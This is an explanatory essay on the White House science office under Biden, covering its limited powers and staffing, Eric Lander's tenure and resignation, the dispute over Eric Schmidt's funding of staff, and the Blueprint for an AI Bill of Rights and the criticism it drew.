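# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Biden: Eric Lander, Alondra Nelson and Arati Prabhakar

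## The White House science office and its new Cabinet seat

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and technology and coordinates research policy across the federal government. It is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff agencies that work directly for the president. Three people ran OSTP for all but the first few months of Joe Biden's term, which lasted from January 2021 to January 2025: the geneticist Eric Lander, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who served as acting director, and Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. During Biden's term, AI rose from a minor item on the office's agenda to one of his stated priorities. OSTP's role in that work depended on the modest powers Congress had given it.

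### What the office can and cannot do

Before OSTP existed, presidents usually took science advice from boards and committees that their successors then disbanded. Richard Nixon abolished the White House science advisory structure, and in 1976 Congress passed a law that replaced it with a permanent office, according to Blevins (2023) in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service study. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The law also allows up to four associate directors, chosen the same way, one of whom may serve as the government's chief technology officer. Biden had nominated no associate directors by the middle of 2023, according to Blevins and Roan (2023) in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Deputies who needed no confirmation led the office's six policy teams instead.

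Under the 1976 act the director advises the president on the scientific side of issues "that require attention at the highest level of Government", evaluates the federal research effort and helps the president coordinate it. Much of the practical influence comes through the yearly budget. OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities and issues a joint memorandum on priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. Agencies use the memorandum as they draft their budget requests. OSTP does not review those drafts before OMB receives them, but it helps OMB examine them afterwards. According to Blevins, the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final decisions.

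OSTP staff also chair or co-chair most committees of the National Science and Technology Council, where agencies that do or fund research agree on common plans. Cabinet secretaries nominally sit on the council, but they and the president rarely attend, and junior officials do the work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has pressed OSTP for years to make better use of these committees and to track agencies' progress towards shared goals.

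Finally, OSTP can publish strategies and policy frameworks. The best known from these years is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a statement of five principles released in October 2022.

None of this lets OSTP regulate companies, so it cannot write rules for an AI developer, inspect a model or fine anyone. Those powers, where Congress has granted them, belong to regulatory agencies. OSTP has somewhat more authority over the federal research agencies. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress directed it to develop uniform policies for those agencies on matters such as research security and to oversee how the agencies carry them out. That authority covers government-funded research, not the products that AI companies sell.

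### A small budget and a borrowed staff

Congress gave OSTP $5 million for fiscal year 2021, its lowest funding since at least 1993 after adjusting for inflation. It gave the office $6.65 million for 2022 and $7.97 million for 2023, which paid for 26 full-time posts in 2022 and an estimated 42 in 2023, according to Blevins and Roan. But the journal Science reported that the office had about 140 staff in February 2022, and the office's own list from that October had 136 names. In 2023, Congress had a request for about $137 million and 533 posts for OMB, whose duties are much wider.

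People paid at least partly by other organizations made up most of the difference. Some were "detailees", civil servants on loan from other agencies, which normally keep paying them. Others came from universities, nonprofits and local governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which permits temporary staff exchanges; their home institutions may pay all or part of the salary. The rest were fellows, typically scientists who have recently finished a doctorate and stay for about a year on a stipend from a scientific society or foundation. OSTP under Biden did not publish how many of each it had. Earlier administrations also relied on such staff. They made up about two-thirds of the office under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and 43 of its 71 workers in February 2020, under Donald Trump.

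The arrangement brings in expertise that $8 million could not buy, but it also means that much of the staff leaves within a few years, and it raises the question of who is paying them. In 2022 Politico reported that money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped to pay at least two people at OSTP, including, for six weeks, its chief of staff. The money went through a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest, since such staff could shape policy in fields where Schmidt had investments. Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, denied any undue influence. It said that 20 other organisations and initiatives had paid into the same fund, that OSTP was "chronically underfunded", and that under the office's founding law the director is to draw on outside personnel "to the fullest extent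 possible".

The law does say that, which answers the charge that the practice was improper in itself. But particular people may still have worked on matters that touched their funder's interests, and outsiders could hardly check while OSTP did not disclose the staffing figures. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the office for records on its externally paid staff in January 2023. Blevins notes that Grassley had received nothing by 6 February, about two weeks after his deadline.

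### Guidance, executive orders and statutes

An office that cannot regulate has to work through documents, and their legal force varies a great deal.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can bind private companies as well as the government, courts enforce it, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress created OSTP by statute, so a president may neglect the office or leave its top post empty but cannot abolish it without Congress.

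An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it as far as the law allows. It creates no new power over private companies and can affect them only through what agencies buy or through authority that an existing statute gives the president. The next president can revoke it. For example, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that the head of OSTP normally co-chairs, rests on executive orders. Each president since 1990 has therefore had to set it up again, and each has changed it slightly. Trump allowed it a chair and 16 other members, and Biden allowed up to 32.

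Agencies must follow OMB memoranda on how to carry out an executive order or a statute. The memoranda rank below both, and a later administration can rewrite them.

OSTP's frameworks are mostly non-binding guidance, with no penalty for ignoring them. They matter if agencies or companies choose to adopt them, or if someone with more authority later copies their content into an order, a contract or a law. A company's voluntary promise to the White House has much the same standing.

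In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*, Prabhakar (2023) described the administration's AI policy to a House subcommittee that September. She cited the Blueprint and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both non-binding, and voluntary commitments from 15 companies, which she called "a bridge to regulation". She said that OMB was drafting instructions for agencies, that an executive order was on the way, and that "additional legislation" would be necessary. Only the Blueprint was OSTP's own publication. The office could help draft the rest, but their authority had to come from elsewhere.

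### The National AI Initiative Office

Biden inherited one AI body established by statute, the National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, created the office to coordinate federal AI research and policy. Under Biden, it sat within the team of the chief technology officer, a post he left vacant.

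Congress gave the new office duties but no budget. Agencies with AI research programmes were supposed to contribute, and the OSTP director was to send Congress a cost estimate every year. Blevins and Roan looked for that estimate in the papers accompanying the 2023 budget but did not find it. Similar, older coordinating offices for nanotechnology, computing and climate research each received between $2.9 million and $8.1 million from their member agencies in 2020.

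For most of its existence, the AI office also had only the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan, and nine advisers in total. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts set up by the same law, warned in May 2023 that the office could not keep up with its legal duties at that staffing level. It asked for at least six full-time permanent staff, and for a chief technology officer "immediately". Although its statute made it hard to abolish, the one White House office that Congress had created to coordinate AI policy was smaller than many university research groups when generative AI became a national issue.

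### The Cabinet seat

On 15 January 2021, five days before his inauguration, Biden named Lander as his choice for OSTP director and presidential science adviser. *President-elect Biden Announces Key Members of his White House Science Team* (2021), the transition's announcement, said that the science adviser would join the Cabinet for the first time. The Cabinet is an advisory body made up of the vice president, the heads of the 15 executive departments and anyone else the president designates. The president can add or drop these designated seats without asking Congress.

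Biden said he created the Cabinet seat "because we think it's that important", as quoted in Science|Business' *Biden puts science top his agenda*. The timing also helps explain the decision, because the country was in the worst winter of the COVID-19 pandemic and Biden had promised to restore trust in science. His predecessor had left the adviser's post empty for 18 months, as The New York Times (2021) recalled that day. AI played little part in the decision. In *A Letter to Dr. Eric S. Lander*, Biden (2021) asked the office five questions, on the lessons of the pandemic, climate change, technological competition with China, the sharing of science's benefits and the long-term health of American research. AI appears once, next to synthetic biology, as an example under the question about China.

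The rank gave OSTP a seat at the Cabinet table but no new legal power, money or staff, and it did not settle which subjects the office was responsible for. In *Biden picks geneticist as science adviser, elevates position to Cabinet* (Borenstein, 2021), Sudip Parikh, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said it signalled an intent to bring scientific expertise into "every policy discussion". Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, likewise thought it showed who would "be in the room when decisions are being made". But he also pointed out, in Scientific American's *Biden Names Top Geneticist Eric Lander as Science Adviser*, that Biden had already given COVID-19 and climate to separate White House teams, and that OSTP always has trouble working out which subjects are its own.

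There was also an objection in principle to the Cabinet seat. Science|Business observed in February 2022 that in most countries, government science advisers give advice but are not involved in carrying it out. A Cabinet member is part of the president's political team, and may find it harder to tell the president that the evidence contradicts his position.

Two former OSTP directors disagreed about how much the Cabinet seat mattered. Neal Lane, who served under Clinton, told Science that it was very important because it gave science "a place at the table". John Holdren, who ran the office for eight years under Obama without a Cabinet seat, cared less about it. He thought the important thing was access to the president, which often comes with a different title, "assistant to the president". That title does not require a Senate vote, and it allows its holder to give the president confidential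 advice. The directors under Clinton and Obama had it, but those under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term did not. Biden's term does not settle the disagreement, because Lander and Prabhakar had both the seat and the title, while Nelson had neither.

Lander took over on 2 June 2021 from Kei Koizumi, a specialist in the federal science budget who had run the office for the administration's first months. In *Hello World*, his opening message as director, Lander (2021) wrote that Biden's letter had set a task for "all of us". He kept the Cabinet seat until he resigned in February 2022 over his treatment of staff. Biden then divided the job between Nelson, as acting director, and Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, as acting science adviser. Neither received the Cabinet seat, which the White House reserved for the confirmed permanent director. Prabhakar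 won confirmation in September 2022, and Biden again combined the roles of director, assistant to the president and Cabinet member. She still signed as director and assistant to the president in *Keeping Our Pact with the American People* (Prabhakar, 2025), five days before the administration ended. Michael Kratsios, Trump's director since March 2025, does not have Cabinet rank.

| Person | Post | Dates | In the Cabinet |
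|---|---|---|---|
| Kei Koizumi | Acting director | 20 January 2021 to 2 June 2021 | No |
| Eric Lander | Director and science adviser | 2 June 2021 to 18 February 2022 | Yes |
| Alondra Nelson | Acting director | 18 February 2022 to 3 October 2022 | No |
| Francis Collins | Acting science adviser | 18 February 2022 to 3 October 2022 | No |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director and science adviser | 3 October 2022 to 20 January 2025 | Yes |

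## Eric Lander's tenure and resignation, 2021 to February 2022

Eric Lander came to OSTP from the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research centre where he was the founding director. He is a mathematician and molecular biologist, and was the lead author of the first paper to describe the human genome in detail. Biden already knew Lander, who had co-chaired the president's council of outside science advisers while Biden was vice president and later sat on the board of the Biden Cancer Initiative, a charity Biden founded.

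Lander ran the office for eight months and spent most of his public effort on medicine. His AI work consisted of a magazine article, a request for public comments and a task force that Congress had ordered. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights grew out of the article, but OSTP finished it after he resigned.

### Confirmation and priorities

The Senate took months to confirm Lander. Senators wanted to know more about his meetings with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, according to WBUR's *Former Broad Director Eric Lander resigns as White House science adviser* (2022). At his hearing Lander called Epstein "an abhorrent individual".

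Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator from Illinois, and others also questioned Lander about two earlier episodes, described in *Science adviser Eric Lander resigns over verbal abuse of staff* (Thomas, 2022). In 2016 he had published a history of the gene-editing technique CRISPR that played down the work of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. They were in a patent dispute with the Broad Institute, which Lander led, so the institute had an interest in who got credit. In 2018 he toasted James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, although he knew about Watson's racist, antisemitic and misogynistic remarks.

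Duckworth urged Lander to explain what he had learned from his mistakes. He admitted misjudgement in both cases, said he had "understated the importance of those key advances" in the CRISPR article, and promised to make diversity and equity central to his work at the White House. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote.

In office, Lander mainly championed two health projects, the Cancer Moonshot and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. The Cancer Moonshot was a research programme that began under Obama in 2016, and Biden relaunched it on 2 February 2022 with Lander at his side. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health was a proposed agency modelled on DARPA. Lander was due to testify about it in Congress on 8 February, the day after he resigned. When the White House thanked him for his service, it mentioned the pandemic, the Cancer Moonshot, climate change and "other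 key priorities", but did not name AI.

### The call for an AI bill of rights

On 8 October 2021 Lander and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson, published an opinion article in WIRED titled *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). They argued that the country needed protection against powerful technologies, much as the original Bill of Rights had protected citizens against a powerful new government.

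Lander and Nelson gave examples from systems already in use. Facial recognition had led to wrongful arrests. A health care algorithm had underestimated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some of them from getting transplants. Hiring software that learns from a company's existing staff can reject qualified applicants who do not resemble them, such as women programmers. Lander and Nelson thought many of these failures were unintentional, and blamed unsuitable data, patchy auditing and development teams too alike to foresee the problems.

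They offered four possible rights for discussion:

- to know when and how AI is influencing a decision that affects one's civil rights or civil liberties;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work;
- to have "meaningful recourse" if an algorithm does harm.

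In the article, Lander and Nelson also compared AI with medicines, cars, children's toys and medical devices. They argued that if it is unacceptable to make a drug or a car that will harm many people, the same must hold for AI. The comparison supports their moral point, but AI had no equivalent of the regulator, empowered by Congress, that must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. Lander and Nelson did not propose one, although they left room for new laws.

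They listed several ways to enforce the rights. The federal government could refuse to buy products that violated them, or require its contractors to use only technologies that complied. Congress and the agencies could adopt new laws and regulations to fill gaps, and states could do the same. OSTP controlled none of these measures. Purchasing rules were the easiest to start with, because a president can direct what agencies buy without waiting for Congress, but they affect only companies that want government business.

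In an early reaction, *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"*, Axios objected that nobody can regulate AI's role in a fair society without first deciding what a fair society looks like, including who should hold power in it. Axios also warned against trying to fix social problems by adjusting the technologies that affect them. That warning is fair for mortgage lending, for example, where software can learn patterns that decades of housing discrimination left in the data. But an audit of the kind Lander and Nelson were asking for can still stop a lender from using a biased program while the debate over what is fair continues.

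### The request for information on biometrics

The same day, OSTP asked the public about biometric technologies, a family of AI systems that use measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face scan, fingerprint, voice or way of walking. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) covered two uses. The first was recognition, which means checking that people are who they claim to be or identifying an unknown person, perhaps from a crowd. The second was inference, in which software estimates a person's attention, stress, fear or other mental state.

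Until then, most public debate and legislation had dealt with the use of facial recognition by police and others to identify people. OSTP pointed to a growing range of uses, such as controlling access to housing, screening job applicants for trustworthiness and monitoring online exams. It asked for evidence on six topics: how organisations used the technology, how they had tested its validity, how secure it was, what harm it did, what good it did, and what rules governed it. The deadline was 15 January 2022.

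*Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay et al., 2022) summarised the answers for the office. OSTP received 130 written submissions, totalling more than 1,000 pages. Industry sent 47 of them, nonprofit foundations and advocacy groups 38, and academics 26. OSTP also held two online listening sessions in November 2021, which 225 people attended. Industry had the largest group, with 71 people, but only 10 of them spoke, compared with 28 of the 54 from civil society.

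Speakers described ride-share drivers who were locked out of work because a face check failed in poor light, and software that misjudged the emotions of people with disabilities or foreign accents. Others reported that people had lost their unemployment benefits because of errors in biometric systems. Respondents also described advantages in airport security, banking and health care. Opinions differed widely on where to allow the technology, but respondents from every sector wanted people to control their own data, and many preferred rules for particular uses to rules for a technology as a whole.

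The synopsis records opinions. Olszewski and colleagues took every statement at face value and checked none of the claims, some of which contradicted each other, so the synopsis cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The respondents were also self-selected, so it is not a poll. OSTP could draw on its specific complaints and proposals, but only from March 2022, after Lander had left.

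### The AI research resource task force

The other AI project of Lander's tenure came from Congress. University researchers often lack the computing power and data that large AI companies have. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, to consult OSTP and set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource. This shared facility would give researchers and students computing power, high-quality data, educational tools and technical support.

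OSTP and NSF launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force on 10 June 2021, eight days after Lander took office. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) lists 12 members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. Lynne Parker of OSTP and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF co-chaired it. The other members included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore of Google and Elham Tabassi of NIST.

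Congress wanted a plan that covered the resource's technical design, who would run it, how to measure its success, and how to protect security, privacy and civil rights. The task force was to send an interim report in May 2022 and a final one that November. Lander said the resource would open opportunities for "bright minds from across America". But the task force could only make recommendations, and building the resource would require money from Congress or from agencies' existing budgets.

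The final report appeared on 24 January 2023, about two months late, after 11 public meetings and two formal requests for comments (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). The project has continued since the change of administration. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for the resource, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, 2026). Each university had a member on the original task force. OSTP can claim part of the credit for the planning, but a statute already backed the idea before Biden took office, and NSF has continued the work.

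### The workplace investigation

In autumn 2021 the White House began investigating Lander's treatment of his staff after a complaint from Rachel Wallace, a civil servant who had worked for the government since the Clinton administration. She had been OSTP's general counsel until Lander demoted her to deputy counsel. Politico broke the story in February 2022, and Thomas describes its reporting in detail.

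BuzzFeed News' *Eric Lander Has Resigned As Biden's Science Adviser After Bullying Staff* reported that the inquiry lasted two months. Politico reported that the inquiry reached its conclusions in December. Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, later said that "the full process" ended at the very end of January. Both dates could be right if officials reached their findings in December and took until January to decide how to respond.

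The investigators found that Lander had broken the White House's Safe and Respectful Workplace Policy. They found credible evidence for Wallace's account of bullying and concluded that he had punished her by shutting her out of meetings and assignments. They also found that several women had complained to colleagues that he talked down to them or was harsh with them in front of others.

The review did not find that Wallace's demotion had been "procedurally improper". The White House said the review also found no credible evidence of gender discrimination and found her reassignment appropriate, WBUR reported.

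The remedies were mild. Everyone at OSTP had to take training on the policy, including those who had suffered from Lander's conduct. Lander had to hold more meetings with subordinates, such as "brown-bag sessions". The White House planned to review his behaviour again after 30 to 45 days.

Someone on the staff then leaked a recording of an internal briefing on the findings to Politico's Alex Thompson. Fourteen current and former employees, whom Politico did not name, gave Thompson accounts that went further than the official findings. They alleged that Lander insulted people, shouted at them, and questioned them on subjects outside their expertise until they admitted ignorance. They said he did this to men as well as women, but six thought he seemed to enjoy embarrassing women in front of others. Eight considered the remedies inadequate. One recalled Lander saying after an encounter, "I hate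 that I do it." The number of employees and their agreement with the official findings make the allegations hard to dismiss.

On Friday 4 February 2022, as Politico prepared to publish, Lander apologised to his staff by email. "It is never acceptable for me to speak that way," he wrote, as quoted in Heidt's *Eric Lander Allegedly Bullied, Disrespected Staff*. Wallace was so dissatisfied with the email that she spoke to Politico under her own name. She said that when people asked questions, Lander had retaliated by ridiculing them, taking away their duties or driving them out, and that he had left "numerous women" in tears.

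Politico published its story on Monday 7 February. That afternoon the White House still said that Lander would stay. The American Association for the Advancement of Science withdrew its invitation for him to speak at its annual meeting, and by the evening he had resigned, effective no later than 18 February. NHPR's *Top White House science adviser announces resignation after reports of bullying* (2022) quotes his resignation letter, in which he said that he had meant to push himself and his colleagues towards shared goals, but that his words to both men and women had "crossed the line at times into being disrespectful and demeaning". He wrote, "That was never my intention. Nonetheless, it is my fault and my responsibility."

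### Biden's promise and the White House's defence

On his first day in office, Biden had told his appointees that if he heard any of them treat a colleague with disrespect, "I will fire you on the spot", with "no ifs, ands, or buts". On 7 February, reporters repeatedly asked Psaki why Lander still had a job.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 7, 2022* (2022), Psaki answered that the promise had led to the workplace policy and that the policy had worked. She said it had given staff a way to complain and had led to a thorough investigation, after which senior officials told Lander that his behaviour was inappropriate and that they would monitor him. When a reporter said this did not sound like zero tolerance, she replied that the aim was to prevent such behaviour "from ever happening again".

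An employer that dismisses people on an accusation alone will sometimes dismiss the wrong ones, and an investigation protects both sides. The need for a process explains why the White House did not fire Lander in the autumn, but not why it kept him after completing its investigation and accepting the findings. Some OSTP staff told Politico that his stature and connections protected him. They meant his ties to Biden and perhaps to Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had once led the foundation that funds the Broad Institute. Nobody has shown that these ties affected the decision.

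Accounts also differ on whether Lander chose to resign or was forced out. The following day, Psaki said it "was made clear to him" on Monday that he could no longer lead OSTP effectively, but she also said that Biden had not sought his resignation and "He made that decision himself" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 8, 2022*). SpacePolicyOnline wrote in *Biden Designates Acting White House Science Officials* that Lander "was basically fired". WBUR, with contributions from the Associated Press, reported that he came to believe his position was untenable.

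Psaki's two statements are compatible if someone other than Biden delivered the message, but she did not say who did. The timing is clearer than the motive. The White House had known the findings for at least a week, and probably since December. Lander lost his post within a day after they became public.

### Eric Schmidt's money

Wallace was also central to the dispute over Eric Schmidt's indirect funding of OSTP staff, which Politico reported on 28 March 2022, seven weeks after Lander resigned.

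Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, is a limited liability company and reportedly could not itself pay staff on loan to the government. It instead gave money to the Day One Project, a programme of the Federation of American Scientists, and the federation paid the fellows. Citing Politico's reporting, the Office of Senator Grassley (2023) described an August 2021 email in which an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff's six-week fellowship at OSTP ended when he became the office's acting chief of staff.

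Wallace said she and others on the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures" and worried about the influence this gave the organisation. She filed a formal complaint in March 2022, according to The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway*. Politico counted more than a dozen OSTP employees who had been associates of Schmidt in some way, though that is a much looser tie than a salary. Schmidt also chaired the board of the Broad Institute, where two OSTP officials continued to work part-time.

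The objection had force because Schmidt owned stakes in AI companies. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, lists his holdings, including Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, Abacus.AI, and Sandbox AQ, a company spun out of Google's parent that combines AI with quantum technology. OSTP was meanwhile considering what rights people should have against AI systems, and so what obligations companies like these might face.

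Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements", as The Washington Times (2022) reported. The White House said the relationship was not unusual, and outside funding of OSTP staff was indeed an old practice. However, disclosure only makes an interest known to officials, and did not address Wallace's concern about the interest's possible effects.

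In a letter of 10 January 2023, Senator Grassley asked for the names and duties of everyone at OSTP on a temporary staff exchange under Biden, the agreements setting out how conflict-of-interest laws applied to them, and the office's communications with Schmidt's organisations. The letter was still unanswered in early February.

Neither Winters nor Grassley named an AI decision at OSTP that the money had changed. Winters argued more broadly that federal policy put AI development ahead of people's rights, and that this suited Schmidt. But most of his evidence concerned the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Schmidt chaired and that urged Congress to spend far more on AI research. The research resource fits that agenda, but Congress had ordered the task force before any of Biden's appointees arrived. OSTP's own main AI project, the bill of rights,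 conflicted with it. Winters himself noted that a new policy group funded by Schmidt had dismissed protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling".

This makes it unlikely that Schmidt's money set the office's direction on AI. It could still have had smaller effects, such as a proposal that someone softened or never made, and evidence of those would most likely be in the records that Grassley requested.

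## Alondra Nelson and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In February 2022, Biden divided Lander's job between two people. Alondra Nelson, who had been Lander's deputy for science and society, took charge of OSTP, and Francis Collins became acting science adviser. Nelson is a sociologist who studies how new technologies affect society and how racism has shaped science and medicine. She was the first social scientist and the first Black woman to lead the office. She was more responsible than anyone else for the Blueprint, the office's best-known work on AI.

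### The division of Lander's post

Collins did not report to Nelson and had no office at OSTP, according to *Science*. He was to advise Biden on science generally and seek Congress's support for two health projects, the Cancer Moonshot and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Yet Nelson's staff included the health division that was helping coordinate both projects across the government.

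Neal Lane, Clinton's former science adviser, thought this overlap would cause confusion. "Who's in charge?" he asked. He feared that senior officials would treat Nelson as Collins's deputy, running the office while Collins took the public role. In a Nature article that Scientific American republished as *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*, he also said that OSTP's director should always be the president's science adviser, because no other federal agency has expertise across all of science and technology.

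John Holdren, who had held both roles under Obama, expected no "glitches". He thought Nelson and Collins would work well together and that Biden would turn to Nelson on subjects Collins did not know. Biden also needed a prominent biomedical scientist to argue for the health projects in Congress, and biomedicine was not Nelson's field. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought Nelson should have had both jobs, as Physics World's *Eric Lander resignation leads to controversial split of US presidential science adviser* reported.

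The lines of authority were unclear, as Lane said, but this mattered much less for AI than for health because Collins's main assignments were medical. The White House listed "a people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies" among OSTP's priorities under Nelson.

Nelson's other lasting act as head of the office was to issue a memo in August 2022 giving federal agencies until the end of 2025 to start making the research they fund free to read as soon as it is published.

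### Drafting the Blueprint

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, the day after Arati Prabhakar took over as director. Nelson wrote the launch announcement with Friedler and Fields-Meyer, and signed it as a deputy director, the role she had returned to. She had also co-written the WIRED article that began the project and had led OSTP for more than half of the year-long project.

That year OSTP held six panel discussions with think tanks and advocacy groups, on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, welfare and health care. Some panels included opponents. The one on welfare had both the chief executive of ID.me, which sells identity checks, and a lawyer from Philadelphia Legal Assistance. OSTP also drew on the responses to its biometrics request, and met privately with companies and advocates. Its published list of those meetings includes Google,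 Meta, Microsoft, the Innocence Project, the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Special Competitive Studies Project (a policy group that Eric Schmidt funds), but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Which systems it covers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) uses a two-part test for what it covers rather than a definition of AI. First, the technology must be an "automated system", meaning any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, help with decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. Web hosting, data storage and similar infrastructure do not count if they have no influence on such matters. Second, the system must be one that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

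This test would cover a spreadsheet formula that ranks prospective tenants but probably not a neural network that recommends films. OSTP chose the broad wording because technical definitions go out of date and simple tools can do the same harm as advanced ones. Its examples include facial recognition, content moderation, exam monitoring, credit scoring and electrical grid controls.

The five principles fill about three pages. For each principle, a much longer technical companion describes harms that have already happened, sets out what developers and users of a system should do, and gives examples of laws and practices that already do some of this. In one case, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Her doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without pain relief.

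### A hiring algorithm under the five principles

Suppose that a retail chain buys software that reads job applications, scores the applicants and passes the best ones to a recruiter.

Under the first principle, "safe and effective systems", the vendor and the chain would consult workers and outside experts early, then test the software in conditions close to real use. They would compare its results with those of the recruiters it is meant to help, and be prepared to abandon it. They would also need a good reason for every piece of data they used. The fact that many of the chain's successful managers had played team sports would not by itself justify giving applicants extra points for sport. After launch, the chain would keep checking the scores for accuracy and give independent evaluators access to the system.

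The second principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination, which OSTP defines as unjustified treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The companion describes a real hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Deleting each applicant's sex from the data would not have solved the problem, because the word still indicated it. To follow the principle, the vendor would have to look for such proxies and remove them, or at least limit their weight. It would also compare scores across groups and choose the version of the model with the least adverse effect. If the vendor could not reduce a harmful disparity enough, the employer should reconsider using the software.

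Data privacy, the third principle, would limit the chain to the information it strictly needed. OSTP treats employment as a "sensitive domain", so the chain could not sell applicants' data and would need their consent to use it for anything but hiring. Limiting data can conflict with the second principle, because comparing scores by race or disability requires knowing who belongs to which group. The companion recommends keeping demographic data separate from the system, protecting it, and in some cases testing only a sample.

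"Notice and explanation" means that applicants would know in advance that software would score them and who built it. Anyone it rejected would get an accurate explanation then or soon afterwards. For sensitive domains, OSTP also called for "fully-transparent models" that people can understand by examining them directly. No large language model meets that standard today, so a chain that scored applicants with one would fall short even if the scores were accurate and fair.

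The last principle is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". An applicant could ask for a person to read the application instead of software, without being penalized for asking. Someone whose CV the software had misread could appeal to a trained employee who could reverse the result, and the chain would have to fix its system to prevent the mistake from recurring. But the right to opt out applies only "where appropriate". A chain with 100,000 applicants might well argue that human review for everyone who wanted it was not appropriate, and the Blueprint provides no way to settle the dispute.

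### No legal force, and two exceptions

OSTP had no power to settle it either. It wrote in the Blueprint's disclaimer that the document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Nobody can sue under it, so if the chain's software discriminated against women, they would have to rely on existing civil-rights law.

Under the disclaimer, the principles are also not meant to limit any lawful activity of the police or intelligence agencies. OSTP accepted that police may need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. For defence and national security, it deferred to the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' own AI principles, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible".

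Yet the appendix lists predictive policing, licence plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover. A police chief could fairly conclude that the principles applied to the department's cameras but did not require any changes.

### Civil-rights critics and the question of enforcement

The ACLU welcomed the Blueprint but wanted the government to enforce its principles, with no "loopholes or carve-outs" for police and national security, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, a commentary on a panel discussion, called the exception for law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation. It also doubted that companies that profit from opaque AI would regulate themselves, and concluded that legislation might be the only way to enforce the rights. The Computing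 Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) pointed out that OSTP had not recommended any legislation.

Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, was harsher. In Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It*, he called the document "a blueprint for normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance". His group thought it endorsed police use of AI at a time when over a dozen cities had banned tools such as facial recognition. His description is too strong, because the text opposes continuous surveillance in schools, workplaces and housing. But his complaint about policing is much the same as the ACLU's, and OSTP had no good answer to it.

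In the Lawfare article *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, Alex Engler defended the Blueprint against the charge that it was toothless. He wrote that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" because enforcement belongs to the agencies, many of which were already acting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had said that lenders must explain why they refuse someone credit even if an algorithm made the decision. Engler also preferred rules for particular uses to a single law for all AI, because agencies could learn as they went.

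Engler is right about OSTP's powers. But the agencies' work is weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, since some of it predates the Blueprint. The White House's *FACT SHEET* for the launch includes guidance on hiring software and disability that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued in May 2022. Engler himself found almost nothing on federal law enforcement and no list of next steps for the White House.

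### Business groups, Republicans and the NIST framework

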